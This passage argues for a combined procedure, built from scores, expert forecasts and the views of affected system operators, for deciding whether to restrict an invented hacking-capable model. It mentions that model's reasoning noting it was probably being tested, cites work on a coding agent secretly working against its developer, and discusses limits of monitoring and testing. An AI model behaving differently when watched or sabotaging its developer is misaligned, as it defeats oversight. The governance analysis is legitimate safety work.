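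Involving affected people in decisions about a particular use of AI also depends on the cooperation of whoever is building the system. A hospital may consult patients about its chatbot, but a criminal who builds a fraud tool from a downloaded model will not consult the people it targets. The developer's decision to publish the model's weights is therefore the last one in which potential victims could have a say.

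Suresh and colleagues are right that nobody can list everyone affected in advance. OpenAI could not have known before its tests that its agents would attack Hugging Face. But it could have predicted which kinds of organisation were exposed, such as software hosts, hospitals and banks, and consulted the people who run their systems. For example, the people who run a hospital's systems know how long it can manage without its records and how quickly they would need a warning to protect those records. System operators' experience of past attacks might also improve the forecast of harm, although they could not learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

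## What would a combined procedure for restricting a model look like?

A developer could use a score, experts and affected people together, but the order matters. Experts who see the score first may just repeat it, and affected people can change little if the developer consults them after settling its plan. The company, the model and all the figures in the case below are invented.

A company called Halden has trained Tern, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Halden will run Tern on its own servers. It could let everyone use the model, or only vetted users such as security firms.

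### Fixing the rule before the results

Halden first defines the harm as an attack in the year after release that shuts down a hospital, water company or electricity supplier for at least a day, and that the attackers could not have carried out without Tern. It wants to know the extra risk, meaning how many percentage points higher the chance of at least one such attack would be under general release than under vetted release.

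The developer also decides how it will set a limit on that risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends that developers define risk thresholds, which state how likely and how severe a harm they will accept. A company that has already seen its risk estimate has a strong incentive to call the risk acceptable, and setting the limit in advance removes that incentive.

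Halden's baseline for judging Tern is the models that anyone can already use. If Halden also assumed that rivals would soon release something equally dangerous, Tern would seem to add almost no risk, and the rivals could excuse their own releases in the same way. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could make every company reckless.

Halden will average the forecasts with equal weights because it has no record from which to estimate better ones. It will restrict Tern if the extra risk is greater than the benefit of general release divided by the harm of an attack. It will allow an override only for a fact that the forecasts left out.

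### Collecting the forecasts and the values

Testers find that Tern solves 70% of a set of new hacking tasks. A table that Halden drew up last year with a different group of experts converts this result into the chance that an attempted attack succeeds because of Tern. The chance is 0.04% if everyone can use the model and 0.02% if only vetted users can. With 200 attempts a year, opening the model to everyone would add 0.04 successful attacks a year, or about a 4% chance of one. A fixed rule produces this score, but the table it uses is based on expert judgement.

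Six new experts, two of them Halden employees, then estimate the extra risk privately, before they see the score or one another's answers. They give 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 16%, an average of 6%. When they discuss their reasons, the expert who said 16% realises she has counted attacks that criminals could already carry out with older models. They then estimate privately again, and their answers range from 2% to 10%, with an average of 5%.

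Halden also asks 30 administrators who run computer systems for hospitals and utilities, and 30 maintainers of widely used software. The administrators put the extra risk at 12% on average, because their organisations often take weeks to install a fix. The maintainers put it at 6%.

| Source | Extra risk |
|---|---:|
| Score | 4% |
| Experts | 5% |
| Administrators and maintainers | 9% |
| Average of the three | 6% |

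To measure their values, Halden separately asks the administrators and maintainers how much extra risk of an attack they would accept so that everyone could use Tern for a year. The administrators typically answer 4%, which implies that an attack would be 25 times as bad as losing the year of general access. The maintainers answer 20%, which implies it would be five times as bad. Many maintainers are volunteers who would fail the vetting and want to use Tern to find flaws in their own code.

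### Averaging, a minimum condition and a veto

If Halden averages the two valuations, an attack is 15 times as bad as the lost access, and the limit is 1 in 15, or 6.7%. The outcome would differ if the administrators could impose a minimum condition or a veto.

| Rule | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Is 6% above 6.7%? | Everyone can use Tern now |
| Minimum condition | Have maintainers had 60 days to find flaws with Tern, and administrators 30 more to install the fixes? | Vetted users now, everyone after 90 days at the earliest |
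| Administrators' veto | Is 6% above 4%? | Vetted users only |

The averaged result is sensitive to choices that have nothing to do with how dangerous Tern is. If the administrators had 60% of the weight instead of half, the limit would fall to 5.9% and Halden would restrict Tern. If Halden averaged the two groups' limits (4% and 20%) instead of the valuations behind them, the limit would be 12%.

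The result of a veto depends on who holds it, since maintainers who could veto restrictions would force general release. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company whose risk estimate exceeds its limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, which might then be able to block the release. Giving the veto to a regulator is easier to defend, because a regulator can consider both groups.

The minimum condition seems the best of the three options here. If a year of general access is worth 1, a 90-day delay loses about 0.25 of that value. At the average valuation, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the extra risk by more than 1.7 percentage points (0.25 divided by 15). Early access for maintainers could plausibly do that, because they would fix some flaws before attackers found them. Halden would have missed this option if it had compared only immediate general release with vetted release.

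### Overrides, disagreement and review

Halden adopts the minimum condition. Its head of product asks for an override to skip the delay because Tern refuses most hacking requests. Halden rejects the override because the experts already knew the refusal rate. A tester then reports that in 30 of 200 safety tests, Tern's written reasoning mentioned that it was probably in a test. None of the forecasters knew this, and Tern may behave worse outside tests. Halden accepts this override and makes general release depend on new tests as well as the 90 days.

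It then publishes the separate estimates, so readers can see that the experts' estimates ranged from 2% to 10% and that the administrators would not have accepted the 6% average. It should withhold some details. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured sharing the main findings widely and sharing detailed attack scenarios only with trusted technical bodies.

The participants also generally agreed that new evidence, as well as scheduled dates, should prompt a review of a risk model. Halden sets a review for day 90 and lists the events that would bring it forward, such as an attack that investigators trace to Tern. It also records the assumptions behind the score, including the 200 attempts a year, so that staff can check them against account logs and police reports.

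A first year without an attack would be weak evidence for or against the 6% figure, because an extra risk of that size would usually produce no extra attack. The number of attempted attacks and the time hospitals take to install fixes would be more informative.

### When the disaster has never happened

Halden has no past cases to check its forecast against, and Jackson and colleagues point out that waiting for such evidence would mean waiting for the catastrophes that risk models are supposed to prevent. Estimates built from scenarios may also be too low, because they leave out some routes to harm. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare events could do extreme damage, and recommend modelling those events separately.

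Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. For now, they would have companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and base release decisions on the capability thresholds, because capability tests are more reliable than estimates of harm. This is sensible, but someone still has to estimate how capable a model must be before the risk becomes unacceptable.

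They also describe an arrangement with two risk limits, which many industries use. An activity cannot go ahead if its risk is above the upper limit, and it needs no further precautions if its risk is below the lower one. Between the limits, the company must keep reducing the risk until the next precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth. If Halden's limits were 1% and 15%, a forecast of 6% would fall between them, as would 3% or 12%, so the exact figure would matter less.

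But Halden could not simply copy its limits from another industry. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. AI developers have been slow to state such limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 4% on setting a risk tolerance because the framework relied on vague words such as "acceptable". The assessment recommends stating the maximum risk as a probability and a severity.

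Another proposal is to build several risk models and show where their results differ. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage but both show that the same precaution would reduce it most, and a company could act on that. Jackson and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where combining models produces well-calibrated forecasts. The comparison is limited because weather forecasters soon find out whether it rained and can weight each model by its past accuracy, which is harder to do with models of AI risk.

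Researchers can at least test parts of a risk model. For example, they can measure how much better novices do at a hacking challenge with an AI model's help, and compare the result with what the experts predicted. This would check the estimate for one step of an attack, but not the estimate of how many people would attempt one.

### A model that may recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a valve in a nuclear plant, might behave better because someone is watching. Testers can also underestimate what a model can do by accident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they may give it less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than people will use after release.

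One repair is to make tests more realistic, and another is to give outside testers access to a model's training data and internal workings as well as its outputs. The same paper cites studies suggesting that testers who see only the outputs miss some risks. These studies are a good reason to give testers deeper access, but they don't show that it would let them catch a model that deliberately behaves differently in tests.

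A developer can also monitor for harm after release, to catch new kinds of attack that the tests missed. But Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that nobody can be sure monitoring will detect an attack that nobody has imagined, or estimate the risk that remains if it does not. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience, but do not work out how to show that it is sufficient. For Halden, resilience could mean paper records that let a hospital keep treating patients during an attack. These would help whether or not Tern had hidden something from its testers.

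### Experts who share sources or an employer

Halden's two employees have read the same test reports, and the four outsiders probably rely on those reports too, so all six may make the same mistakes.

Published proposals disagree about whether the same experts should estimate every step in a risk model. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an estimate between assessors, so that one might judge how easily terrorists could acquire a biological agent and another how easily they could release it. An assessor who sees only one step cannot easily steer the total towards the answer the company wants. Murray and colleagues keep the same experts for a whole risk model, because estimating one step helps them estimate the next. They also warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could happen.

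Neither paper tests which arrangement works better. Splitting the work makes more sense for a developer's own staff, who have a reason to want a low total. Outside experts with no stake in the result can more safely estimate the whole attack.

There is a little evidence that experts do not just accept the numbers they are given. Murray and colleagues falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. But the test involved only one expert, and it does not show whether experts notice a mistake that they all share.

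Using language models to simulate experts might not help. In Murray and colleagues' tests, the models' estimates closely matched those of only one of two groups of human experts. Jackson and colleagues add that the method is partly circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that people are trying to assess.

### A developer that judges its own product

Fixing the limit in advance creates a new temptation to lower the estimate. If Halden's table had given a success rate of 0.07% instead of 0.04%, the score would have been 10% and the average 8%, and Tern would have failed the test for general release. No outsider could prove either figure wrong. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that companies could exploit this uncertainty to get the result they want while adding a "veneer of plausibility".

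They propose that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. But outside assessors are not always independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes research on early audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and could sometimes block publication of a bad result. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop would also bar an organisation from auditing a developer it has advised.

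The case for these rules rests largely on experience in financial auditing, where conflicts of interest are well documented. The comparison is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that the rules make assessments of AI more accurate. Few organisations have the staff and computing power to test the most advanced models, so even if auditors rotate, they might still come from the same small group.

The timing of the assessment matters too. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI developers' safety cases from the standpoint of safety engineering. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power develop a safety case from the start of the design until the system is retired, whereas most AI safety cases are meant to justify releasing a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash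 in tests. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written too late may become "paper safety", a formality that approves what the company has already decided.

Halden's procedure starts too late, after the company has paid to train Tern. Before training, Halden could have asked administrators which abilities worried them and considered leaving some material out of the training data. Long use in other industries supports starting early, although Feakins and colleagues offer only a worked example for AI, not evidence that starting early prevents harm.

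### Weights that nobody can recall

Barrett and colleagues examine part of a safety case that depends on the developer detecting a new kind of attack and taking the model offline within seven days. If Halden published Tern's weights, it could not meet that condition, however good its monitoring was, because it could not take other people's copies offline.

Losing control of Tern makes publishing the weights less valuable, even if the forecast is right on average. Suppose the extra risk is equally likely to be 2% or 10% a year, and Halden could learn which it is from a year of account logs. At the average valuation, a year of general access is worth 0.7 after subtracting the expected harm if the risk is 2%, and −0.5 if it is 10%. Publishing the weights for five years is worth 0.5 on average. If Halden instead keeps Tern on its own servers and ends general access after one year if the risk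 proves to be 10%, the five years are worth 1.5 on average.

This supports offering a model through the company's servers first, much as regulators returned natalizumab to the market in controlled stages. The argument assumes that the logs would be informative, and Halden would have no logs for copies running elsewhere. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* discusses hidden patterns that could help investigators trace an output to a particular model. Even if these worked reliably, they would help establish responsibility but would not recover the weights.

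### Does the procedure only put numbers on a guess?

One could object that these steps disguise guesswork. Halden compares 6% with 6.7%, although its experts' estimates range from 2% to 10%. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants similarly worried that adding detail to a risk model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

Barrett and colleagues provide some support for the objection. They applied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases, to the argument about taking a model offline within seven days. This small part of the safety case has seven components, all of which must hold. If the components are independent and equally certain, being 95% confident in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95.

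The choice of formula made a large difference when the inputs were less certain. Multiplying one set of illustrative confidence levels gave 20% confidence in the conclusion, while the more cautious method of adding up the doubts gave zero. A developer could increase confidence in a claim by making several separate arguments for it. If two arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong and fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 4%. But arguments that rely on the same tests may fail together.

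A company accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it writes the number down. Once Halden has published its 4% score, a critic can dispute the 200 attempts or the success rate. Barrett and colleagues found credible figures very hard to obtain, but still concluded that trying to produce them leads to better safety cases. The attempt makes developers look for the weakest parts of their argument. However, Murray and colleagues report that one risk model can take scarce experts up to a month of part-time work.

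This reply is stronger for some harms than others. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies Assurance 2.0 to an AI coding agent that secretly works against its developer, and to a future superintelligence. The coding agent's routes to harm are easier to list, and developers can more plausibly block them. Numbers are more useful for the coding agent because each one refers to a step that somebody can study. Experts may not even agree on what the steps are for a superintelligence, since it does not yet exist.

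Halden should treat 6% and 6.7% as a tie. Its figures are more useful for comparing precautions, where rough numbers may be enough. The 90-day delay is worthwhile if it removes 1.7 percentage points of risk. Anyone who doubts that it would can ask the maintainers how many serious flaws they fixed in the first 60 days.
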